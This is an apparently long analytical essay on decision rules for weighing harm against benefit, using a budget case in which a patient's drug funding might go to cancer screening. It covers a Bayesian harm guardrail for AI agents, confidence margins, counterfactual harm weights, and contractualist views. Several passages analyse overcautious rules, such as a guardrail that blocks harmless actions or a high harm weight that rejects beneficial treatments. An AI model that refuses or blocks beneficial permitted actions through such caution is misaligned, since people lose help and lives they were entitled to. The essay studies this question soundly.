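Manski also shows that, under this rule, a planner who can divide people between two treatments should do so. With the range from −1 to 7, three-quarters would go to the programme. By the formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the largest regret would be 1.5 lives instead of two. This could make sense for a drug that hundreds of people take, but with one patient it would mean a lottery with a 75% chance of ending his treatment.

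### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each with a probability that changes as evidence comes in. It takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, rather than averaging the predictions as an ordinary forecast would, and blocks the action if that figure is above a limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, although nobody knows who. The true risk can't be higher than the highest figure any member gives.

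A number called alpha determines which theories count as plausible. A theory counts if its probability is at least alpha times the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of harm under them is 1%, 10% and 60% respectively. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 6%. If alpha is 0.1, the least likely theory is excluded and the guardrail's figure is 10%. If alpha is 0.04, that theory is included and the figure is 60%. With a limit of 20%, the guardrail would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

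They prove that, for a small enough alpha, the true risk will probably never exceed the guardrail's figure. For 95% confidence, alpha must be less than 5% of the true theory's starting probability. If that probability was 1%, alpha must be below 0.0005. If it was zero because nobody had thought of the theory, the proof doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns which ones give the most reward. If a reward is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With alpha close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. With alpha close to one, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail's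 results were similar to those of a simpler guardrail that used the average forecast. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious theory to the average.

The limit also applies to each action separately. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, would have about a 93% chance of dying.

In the budget case, every plausible theory predicts that the patient will die without his drug, so a guardrail against harm would block the plan even if screening could save a thousand people. To be useful there, the guardrail would have to limit the risk that the plan saves too few people. The region could define "harm" as a programme that causes more deaths than it prevents, but this would treat a plan that falls slightly short the same as one that kills ten people. A better rule would have each theory predict the expected number of lives saved, and allow the plan only if the lowest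 plausible prediction is above one. The proof carries over because it shows that the true theory is probably among the plausible ones. If it is, the true expected number of lives saved can't be below the lowest prediction.

This version would need theories about what happens with and without screening, including theories about hidden causes. Suppose one theory, with a starting probability of 80%, is that screening caused the fall in deaths, and another, with a starting probability of 20%, is that the new surgeon did. If both fit the records equally well, more records of the same kind will leave the odds at four to one. With alpha below 0.2, the surgeon theory will always count as plausible, and because it predicts that screening saves nobody, the guardrail will always block the plan. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, and note that some theories may fit any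 amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

### Choosing the confidence level

The screening plan passes at confidence levels up to about 84%, so it passes at 80% but fails at 90% and 95%. The region can't determine from the records which level to use. Manski points out that the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify the usual error rates in medical trials either (5% for wrong approvals and 10% to 20% for wrong rejections). As with Kaplan's threshold for jurors, the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

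A fixed confidence level also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose one plan would save an estimated 1.5 lives, with a standard error of 0.2, and another would save 100, with a standard error of 65. Each would kill one person. The one-sided 95% lower bounds on lives saved are about 1.2 and −7, so an AI that required 95% confidence that a plan would save more lives than it took would accept the first plan, with an expected net gain of half a life, and reject the second, with an expected net gain of 99 lives.

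*Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* estimates the harm this kind of caution could cause in a trial with 100 patients per group. If a new drug reduced deaths from 25% to 15%, a standard 5% test would miss the benefit in 57.4% of trials. The paper then multiplies the chance of choosing the worse treatment by the resulting increase in the death rate, and looks for the death rates that make this product largest. Averaged over possible trial results, relying on the test could cause up to 7.1 extra deaths per 100 patients, compared with at most 1.2 for choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. The test would need about 4,000 patients per group to do that well.

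A supporter of margins could accept a lower confidence level when refusing would do more harm. But a region that sets the level by comparing the harm of wrongly approving a plan with the harm of wrongly refusing one is reasoning like someone who uses the break-even rule. The margin might still be useful as a commitment, because officials who fix the level before they see any plans can't relax it later for a plan they like.

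### Limits of the guarantee

A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that 95% of the plans a region adopts will be worthwhile. Suppose a region tests 1,000 plans, of which 950 only break even and 50 are good, and the good ones pass half the time. About 48 of the break-even plans (5%) would pass, along with 25 of the good ones. Most of the patients who lost their treatment would have lost it for a plan that did no good on balance. Opocher makes a similar point about minimax regret, which offers a guarantee about the method of producing recommendations but not about any particular recommendation.

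Even the 5% error rate holds only if its assumptions are true. Thomas and colleagues assume that the future works like the past, and warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. Sawarni and colleagues assume overlap and no hidden confounding. Suppose the programme really saves half a life, but the new surgeon makes it seem to save three. With a standard error of 0.5, the lower bound is about 2.2 and the plan passes easily. A wider margin might help, but the region can't tell how wide it should be without some idea of how large the hidden error is.

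### Waiting for more data

A strict margin can also block a good plan for decades. If the programme really saves three lives, it has only a 26% chance of passing with the region's current data. With 2.7 times as much data, the chance would still be 50%, because half of all estimates would fall below three. The region would need about six times as much data as it has now for an 80% chance.

In the district example, a standard error of two requires about 50 records, so 2.7 times as many means about 85 more. With three districts and one round of screening a year, collecting them would take 28 years, and the region would have to wait another ten years to count the deaths from the last round. If the old policy never screens some groups, waiting will produce no evidence about them.

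The region could speed this up by pooling its records with those of other regions. It could also look for separate money to run a trial that assigns screening units by lottery, so that the patient keeps his drug in the meantime. A trial would cost more than waiting, but it could show whether the screening or the surgeon caused the fall in deaths.

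## The view that harm caused should weigh more than benefit given

On this view, a death that the region causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. The region should therefore multiply the patient's death by a harm weight, w, before comparing it with the lives that screening would save. The break-even rule becomes

p × B > w × H, which is the same as p > w × H / B

For a programme that saves either three lives or none, a weight of 1.5 on harm raises the threshold from 33% to 50%, and a weight of two raises it to 67%. With a weight of three or more, the region should keep paying for the drug even if the programme is certain to work.

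The corrected gain in the budget example is 1.5 lives, so any weight on harm above 1.5 reverses the expected-value verdict and the patient keeps his drug. More data wouldn't necessarily change this result. If perfect records showed that programmes like this one save 1.5 lives on average, a region that relied on a lower confidence bound would move the money, but a region that weighted harm twice as heavily as benefit would still refuse.

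### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues for a harm weight by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
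|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Live only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues assert, without citing a survey, that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1. The disease causes all 20 deaths under treatment 1, whereas ten of the people who die under treatment 2 would have lived without treatment. Doctors are held responsible for deaths they cause in a way they aren't for deaths they couldn't prevent. Their first duty in medical ethics is to avoid doing harm, and a patient who sues for negligence must show significant harm.

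A patient who wants only to survive has no reason to share this preference, because his chance of survival is 80% with either treatment. The case for giving harm more weight than benefit must therefore depend on what the doctor does to people.

### Counterfactual harm

To put a number on harm, Richens and colleagues first choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm to a person is how much better off they would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off:

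harm = max(0, U(default) − U(action))

U, the utility, measures how good an outcome is for that person. Nobody observes what would have happened under the default, so we have to average the formula over the possibilities. Benefit is the same calculation with the two terms swapped. The expected gain from an action, compared with the default, then always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Per 100 patients, that is 30 − 0 = 30 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 = 30 for treatment 2, so an AI that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them.

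Their remedy is to maximize a harm-penalized utility instead:

V = U − λ × harm

λ (lambda) is the extra weight on harm. A death already lowers U once, so the total harm weight is 1 + λ. A harm weight of 1.5 therefore means a λ of 0.5. With a harm weight of 2, treatment 2 scores 40 − 2 × 10 = 20, while treatment 1 still scores 30. With a harm weight of 4, treatment 2 is no better than leaving everyone untreated.

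Weighing harm more than benefit is different from disliking risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for a client, Alice. The investment will return $100, give or take $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. One that penalizes variation in the return never makes the $10 trade, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment. One that penalizes harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because losses that the market would have caused anyway don't count as harm done by the assistant.

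Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actions and their outcomes can reliably replace the penalty. For any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which the objective would favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the AI were retrained. The proof does not show that an AI is likely to meet such a change.

They tested the penalty on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to randomized trials. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. One slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 50% with a 0.2% loss of effect, and another cut it by 90% with a 2% loss. If that is right, doctors could avoid most of the harm with little loss of benefit. But even with λ set to 100, the best dose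 only fell to 17.3 mg, which suggests that the expected harm was already small compared with the benefit.

The 90% figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses. The trials measured average responses, which can't show who would have been better off without the drug.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

If researchers ran a very large randomized trial of each treatment in the table, both trials would find that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. The researchers could not tell from these results that one treatment kills people who would have lived without it.

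The formulas that Kallus derives give the smallest and largest share of patients that a treatment could be harming:

smallest = max(0, survival without treatment − survival with treatment)

largest = min(survival without treatment, deaths with treatment)

Each treatment raises survival, so the smallest possible share of people it kills is zero. Anyone it kills must be among both the 50% who would have lived without it and the 20% who die with it, so the largest possible share is 20%. The range is therefore 0 to 20% for both treatments. The true shares are 0% for one and 10% for the other, but a larger trial would not narrow the range.

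Information about the patients can narrow it. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups with very different prospects.

| Group | Survival untreated | Survival with treatment 1 | Survival with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Negative test | 10% | 64% | 80% |

Applying the formulas to each group and averaging gives a range of 0 to 7% for treatment 1 and 5% to 15% for treatment 2. The test proves that treatment 2 harms some people, because survival falls from 90% to 80% among those who test positive. But a doctor who cared only about the number of survivors would already give those patients treatment 1 and the others treatment 2, and 88% would live.

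Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate harm that a treatment does directly from harm through an intermediate step, such as a toxic side effect. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but the two effects cancel out and nobody is worse off overall. They show that even randomized trials can only give a range for each kind of harm.

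### Choosing a treatment from a range

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out how to use a harm weight when only the range is known. They sort patients into the same four groups as the table of two treatments, and call treatment harmless, useful, harmful or useless depending on the group. Their utilities are asymmetric because a harmful treatment can lose more than a useful one gains. If the treatment itself costs nothing, a doctor who knew the size of each group should treat when

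average effect on survival > (w − 1) × share harmed

If harm has a weight of one, only the average effect matters, regardless of the share of people harmed. Treatment 2 raises survival by 30 percentage points overall and harms 10% of people, so it passes at any weight below four. Treatment 1 harms nobody, so it passes at any weight.

The doctor doesn't know the share harmed, so one option is to assume the worst case, 20%. Either treatment would then save 50 patients in 100 and kill 20, and the doctor would accept it only if the weight on harm was below 2.5. A doctor with a weight of three would reject both treatments, including the one that harms nobody, and 30 more patients in every 100 would die than with treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a minimax regret rule, which here gives the same answer as assuming the middle of the range, 10%, and under which the doctor would accept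 both treatments at a weight of three.

They applied these rules to right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs to help diagnose very ill patients. The data covered 5,735 people in intensive care, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. It appeared to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors had chosen which patients had the procedure, so hidden confounding could have distorted the estimate.

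The researchers varied the harm weight from 0.5 to 2. One set of rules used only a patient's predicted chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had an order not to resuscitate. When harm and benefit had equal weight, only patients with no such order and a predicted chance below 50% got the catheter. As the weight on harm rose, the cutoff fell, until nobody got the catheter under the rule that guards against doing worse than never using it.

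A second set of rules used ten clinical variables. The equal-weight rule might give a harmful catheter to as many as 6% of patients and withhold a useful one from more than 18%. A rule that treated almost nobody would do almost no harm, but it might withhold a useful catheter from up to 25% and had a higher expected death rate than the equal-weight rule. The percentages harmed or denied help are worst cases, and the true figures could be much lower. The difference in death rates, however, is an estimate of what would actually happen if the region used the more cautious rule.

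### Which harm weights data can support

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove how far this problem extends. A loss is a number for how bad a decision is, and theirs may depend on what would have happened under every option. For a choice between treating and not treating, a loss is additive if it has the form

loss = f(d, Y(1)) + g(d, Y(0)) + k(Y(0), Y(1))

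where d is the decision and Y(1) and Y(0) are the two potential outcomes. The term k can depend on both outcomes at once, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when anyone compares two policies. Each of the other terms needs only one outcome, which a trial can measure in one group of patients.

An additive loss can penalize treating a patient who dies, and it can penalize treating a patient who would have lived without treatment. It can't add a further penalty only when both are true, which is what a harm weight above one does. Koch and Imai prove that data can identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. This holds even with unlimited data, overlap and no hidden confounding.

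Koch and Imai prove that, with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the decision and what actually happens. For example, penalizing treatment when the patient would have lived without it has the same effect on the ranking as rewarding non-treatment when the patient lives. So when a doctor chooses between treatment and no treatment, either her harm weight gives the same ranking as some ordinary loss, or in general no amount of data can confirm the ranking.

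With three or more options, a loss that data can support may rank them in a way that no ordinary loss would. For example, a judge might release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. The loss could include one penalty for supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released without supervision, and a larger one for detaining him. Data can support these penalties because each depends on a single unobserved outcome. An AI that compares several budget plans could similarly penalize a drastic plan when a milder one would have worked.

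Outcomes with two values, such as life and death, are also an exception if treatment never makes anyone worse off, because every loss is then additive. But in that case the extra weight on harm has no effect, since the treatment harms no one.

### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Some statisticians think a treatment should count as harmful if people in some recognizable group do worse on average with it than without it. This interventionist definition doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same person without the treatment. Under it, Treatments 1 and 2 are equally harmless until someone finds a characteristic, such as the blood test result, that identifies the people who do badly.

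In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) defend this definition against an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. In the example, a randomized trial shows that a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that it would kill 21% of men. Mueller and Pearl concluded that only counterfactual reasoning could detect the danger. Sarvet and Stensrud instead divided the men by whether they would have chosen to take the drug. It lowers the death rate by 70 points among those who would have and raises it by 70 points among those who wouldn't have. Comparing average outcomes within each group therefore detects the harm and identifies which men should not be given the drug.

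They prove that data establish that a treatment does counterfactual harm exactly when the data establish average harm in at least one such group. The result weakens the claim that an AI needs counterfactuals to detect harm. It doesn't settle how much weight to give harm that may have occurred but that the data can't establish.

The interventionists' main objection to giving harm extra weight is that more people die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this point about counterfactual rules in general. Suppose someone improves treatment 2 so that it cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. Survival is then five percentage points higher than with treatment 1. But 7.5% of all patients would have lived without treatment 2 and are killed by it, so with a harm weight of two its score is 42.5 − (2 × 7.5), or 27.5, against 30 for treatment 1. A doctor who followed these scores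 would choose treatment 1 and lose five more patients in every 100.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses a sharper version by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player of Russian roulette can choose a gun that kills with probability one in six or one that kills with probability one in seven. If the two guns' results are independent, there is a 14% chance that switching to the safer gun saves him and a 12% chance that it kills him when the other gun would not have. If being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it, he should keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

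Koch and colleagues reply that giving more weight to harm looks reasonable with the same numbers in another setting. Suppose cash bail would prevent 14% of defendants from being rearrested but cause another 12% to be rearrested. A judge might refuse to impose it because she cares more about harm done by the state than about crimes the state fails to prevent. They also prove that such preferences are consistent, meaning they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, if they apply to everything that would have happened under each option.

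This answers the charge of incoherence, but a consistent preference isn't necessarily a good one. The roulette player has no reason to care which gun would have spared him. The judge has a reason for her preference, because she is coercing some people partly to benefit others. The budget decision is more like the judge's, since the patient who loses his drug gets nothing from the screening. Giving extra weight to harm is much harder to justify when a doctor chooses between two treatments for the same patient.

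Comparing options two at a time causes another difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

- Without treatment, one in six patients die and the rest still have the latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a form that resists strong antibiotics.
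- With weak antibiotics, one in six are cured without side effects and the rest develop a form that resists weak antibiotics.

From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak ones, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without them. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with none. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no antibiotics to strong ones and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no antibiotics.

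The trouble arises partly because this rule counts how many people are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures these separately, as a harm rate and a harm value, and extends both to repeated decisions with several possible actions. A region can avoid cycling among options by measuring all harm against one fixed baseline, which gives each option a single score, but the choice of baseline then matters even more.

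### Harm measured against what people can expect

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and taking it rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation can hold fixed some things that actually happened, which matters when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing the bombing with inaction would show no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, and conclude that the bombing harmed the refugees. By the same reasoning, the region would harm the budget patient even if the national government was about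 to withdraw his drug.

The definition by Beckers and colleagues also covers harm done by the default action itself. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the patient is no worse off than if the doctor had followed the guidelines, so that comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues count the reaction as harm because the patient is worse off than he could normally expect to be.

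They accept that people will disagree about the default. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. Whether an act counts as what they call strict harm also depends on which options were available. If a self-driving car can only hit a stationary car or swerve into a fence, swerving injures its driver but spares him something worse, so it isn't strict harm. Swerving would be strict harm if the car could also have alerted him and he would have steered to safety.

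Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition sometimes labels harmless actions as harmful, is impractical to calculate except in simple models, and can't handle a continuous choice such as a drug dose. They offer a more complicated definition for cases with a second threat, but Beckers and colleagues reply that it gives the analyst too much freedom to choose which causal paths count.

For the region, the definitions differ most in how they treat the people who need screening. If current practice is the default action, continuing it can't harm anyone, however many people die of undetected cancers, but it can if harm is measured against a default level of well-being. Suppose people in the region are entitled to the screening that their neighbours already get. Refusing the programme then harms the people it would have saved, so the harm weight applies to their deaths as well as the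 patient's. The weight cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the comparison, and the region should start screening whatever the weight is. A weight of two protects the patient only if he is entitled to his drug and they aren't entitled to screening.

### Known and unknown victims

The identification problem doesn't affect the harm to the budget patient, because he is certain to die without the drug. The region can therefore weight his death without guessing who would have lived. It doesn't need a counterfactual utility to do this, because an ordinary utility that assigns a loss of 1.5 or 2 to his death gives the same answer.

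The same problem arises for the people in the screening programme, because the corrected gain of 1.5 lives is net of any deaths from screening. If those deaths also count as harm that the region causes, the weight applies to them too.

| Lives screening saves | Deaths screening causes | Weight at which the plan only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.11 |

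All three rows have the same net gain, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from ordinary screening records. The plan passes in every row at a weight of one and fails in every row above 1.5. At a weight of 1.2, it passes only if screening kills fewer than 1.5 people.

The region could reasonably apply the extra weight only to the harm done to the patient. People who accept an invitation to screening take a small risk for a chance to benefit themselves, while the patient would lose his life for a programme that can't help him. The threshold would then be 1.5, no matter how many people the screening harms.

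It is still unclear how large the weight should be. Ben-Michael and colleagues try values up to 2 and Richens and colleagues try values up to 101, but no one could tell which is right from the trials or records they use. A modest weight is enough to protect the budget patient, but if the corrected gain were 30 lives, protecting that patient would take a weight above 30.

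## The view that some harms cannot be bought with expected benefit

However high the harm weight, a large enough expected benefit can still outweigh the patient's death. Some philosophers and courts reject this kind of weighing. The more moderate among them think that only claims comparable to the patient's can be weighed against his, so small benefits to other people never add up to a reason for stopping his drug. The strictest hold that nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever the result. On that view, if stopping the drug counts as killing, the estimate of lives saved has no bearing on the decision.

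### The separateness of persons

Sitting through an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache is sensible because the same person bears the pain and gets the relief. John Rawls and other philosophers objected that adding up welfare across a population treats it as one large person, whose gains can make up for losses, when in fact the people who lose get nothing back. *So severe and close restraint* describes how critics use this objection, known as the separateness of persons, against cost-benefit analysis. They argue that nobody can justify a policy to the people it sacrifices by pointing to total welfare.

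In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many millions are watching. No viewer would lose anything close to what Jones is suffering, and no single person experiences all the viewers' disappointment combined.

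Scanlon's contractualism turns this view into a general test, under which an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). The decision-maker compares people's objections one at a time and picks the option whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any other option.

The argument is much weaker when people on both sides face death. If the region had a list of three women who would live only with screening, it could compare each of them with the patient and find four equally strong claims. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side settle such ties. Rüger notes that philosophers dispute Scanlon's argument for this, but he finds it highly plausible that two claims outweigh one of equal strength. On that view, the region should stop the drug. The patient's protection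 therefore has to rest either on the screened people having weaker claims, because each has only a small chance of benefiting, or on a ban on what the region would do to him.

### Which claims can be added up

Few people want to ban addition altogether. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two judgements that he thinks many people share. We should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out his principle in steps, which come to roughly this:

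1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones, and satisfies the larger total.

In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve explains how strong individual claims must be before enough of them can outweigh a life. Morality lets people give their own interests some extra weight. Someone may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat. Since each person with a sore throat would have to give way, he argues, a million of them have to give way too. Enough arms can outweigh a life because each person may put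 saving her own arm first. The philosopher Frances Kamm had argued that even 10,000 people's claims to be cured of paraplegia can't outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death. Voorhoeve finds it absurd that the NHS should have to follow that rule.

His principle fits common judgements well, but Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, observes that people who hold such views defend them largely by intuition. The views also have trouble with chains of comparisons. Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, enough lost arms outweigh those cases of paraplegia, enough lost fingers outweigh the arms, and so on down to sore throats. Each step compares harms of similar size, so every claim is relevant. Yet these views also hold that no number of sore throats can outweigh a death. An AI that used such a view to compare budget plans two at a time could therefore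 rank them in a circle.

In the budget case, the answer depends on whether each claim is to a lower risk of death or to being saved from death. With a corrected gain of 1.5 lives, screening lowers each of the 30,000 people's risk of death by one in 20,000. Most people would probably agree that someone should accept a risk that small to save a stranger from certain death. If so, the claims are like claims to relief from a sore throat, and they wouldn't add up even if the region screened 30 million people and saved 1,500 of them. But if the claims belong to the particular people who will die of cancer without screening, each is as strong as the patient's.

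### Prospects and outcomes

Philosophers call these two approaches ex ante and ex post. Ex ante views judge each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post views judge the losses people will actually suffer. Rüger explains the difference with an example by Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante form of contractualism. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of three vaccines.

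| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest objection ex ante | Strongest objection ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, but with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

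An ex post contractualist prefers vaccine 1 to the other two. Frick prefers vaccine 2, because a guardian who cared about only one child would choose it. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that it is fine to act in one person's expected interest, and that dealing with a group may just consist of many dealings with individuals.

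Frick's second example closely resembles the budget decision. A miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could lower the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because that miner faces certain death and each of the others would gain only two percentage points in their chance of survival. By the same reasoning, the region should keep paying for the drug, since the patient's claim is 20,000 times as strong as any screened person's.

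However, Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" if there are 1,000 other miners and the rescue would lead to 20 expected deaths. He would then add a separate principle about the overall loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much on its own if it needs another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. In the region's case, Frick's view therefore protects the patient when the gain is 1.5 lives, but perhaps not when it is 20.

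Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the ex post approach. Two boys, Adam and Bill, are going blind. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which is worth 0.8 to each. Another would give one boy perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine is better for each boy in expectation, at 0.825. But someone who cares about the worse-off child would reject it if she knew which boy would do worse, whether that was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should reject it now, because she already knows what she would choose with full information.

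They connect this to a US task force's 2009 advice against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Even if that is right, each woman with an undiagnosed cancer loses far more than each of the others gains.

The same principle does not settle the budget case. Suppose the programme's true average is 1.5 lives and the actual number varies by chance. The programme then has about a 22% chance of saving nobody, a 33% chance of saving one person and a 44% chance of saving two or more. If the region knew the outcome, it would keep the drug in the first case and start screening in the last. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument does not apply when the best choice depends on the missing facts. Rüger suggests that an ex post contractualist should consider how likely it is that enough people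 will die to outweigh the single claim. He puts that probability at about 60% in the original mine case. In the budget case it is 44%, which is at best a weak reason to stop the drug. If the expected gain were 30 lives, however, screening would almost certainly save at least two people, and the ex post view would clearly favour the programme, while a strict ex ante view would still favour the drug.

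### Identified and statistical victims

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted a little girl who needs an expensive operation with a report that, without a new tax, hospitals will get worse and cause slightly more preventable deaths. Many people would donate to the girl, but few would respond to the report. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) define this effect as a stronger inclination to help people already known to be at high risk than to help people who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. They write that, as a result, health systems put treatment before prevention.

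Frick's theory partly justifies this inclination, because a known victim often faces a much higher risk than anyone else. But it also makes ignorance matter in strange ways. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for being unharmed, disfigurement scores 9.5, so shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. An ex ante contractualist must now let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. It is hard to see why not knowing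 who that is should make the killing acceptable.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* identifies a deeper problem, which is that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. "Zeta" has a 1 in 26 chance of dying and "the person in the ordinary box" is certain to die, yet Zeta may be that person. Similarly, a screened woman has a 1 in 20,000 chance of benefiting, while "the woman whose life screening will save" would certainly die without it.

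*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's objections only for objective risk, meaning chance in the world itself, and never for ignorance about who will be harmed. The person in the opaque box then has as strong an objection as Zeta. Some women in the region already have a tumour that will kill them without screening, and their claims would be nearly as strong as the patient's, even though nobody knows who they are. Women whose cancers depend on future chance events would have much weaker claims. This distinction seems better than one based on whether victims can be identified, but screening records won't show how many women belong in each group.

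### Prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

So far, the patient's claim has depended on how it compares with other people's. Deontological theories can protect him more directly, because they forbid some kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, even when the act would do more good than harm. Absolutists think such a ban has no exceptions. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what the ban requires of people who don't know whether an act falls under it. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he is trying to kill them but not if he is innocent, and nobody can be sure which is true.

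An absolutist could ban any act that might kill an innocent person, but that would rule out almost everything, including the screening programme, since unnecessary operations sometimes kill. A ban only on acts that are certain to kill an innocent person would almost never apply, because even a gun fired at someone's head may misfire, as Barbara Fried points out in a passage that Rüger quotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a related problem when tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate their decisions. But the absolutist can't solve the problem by multiplying probabilities and values, because the ban has no finite value.

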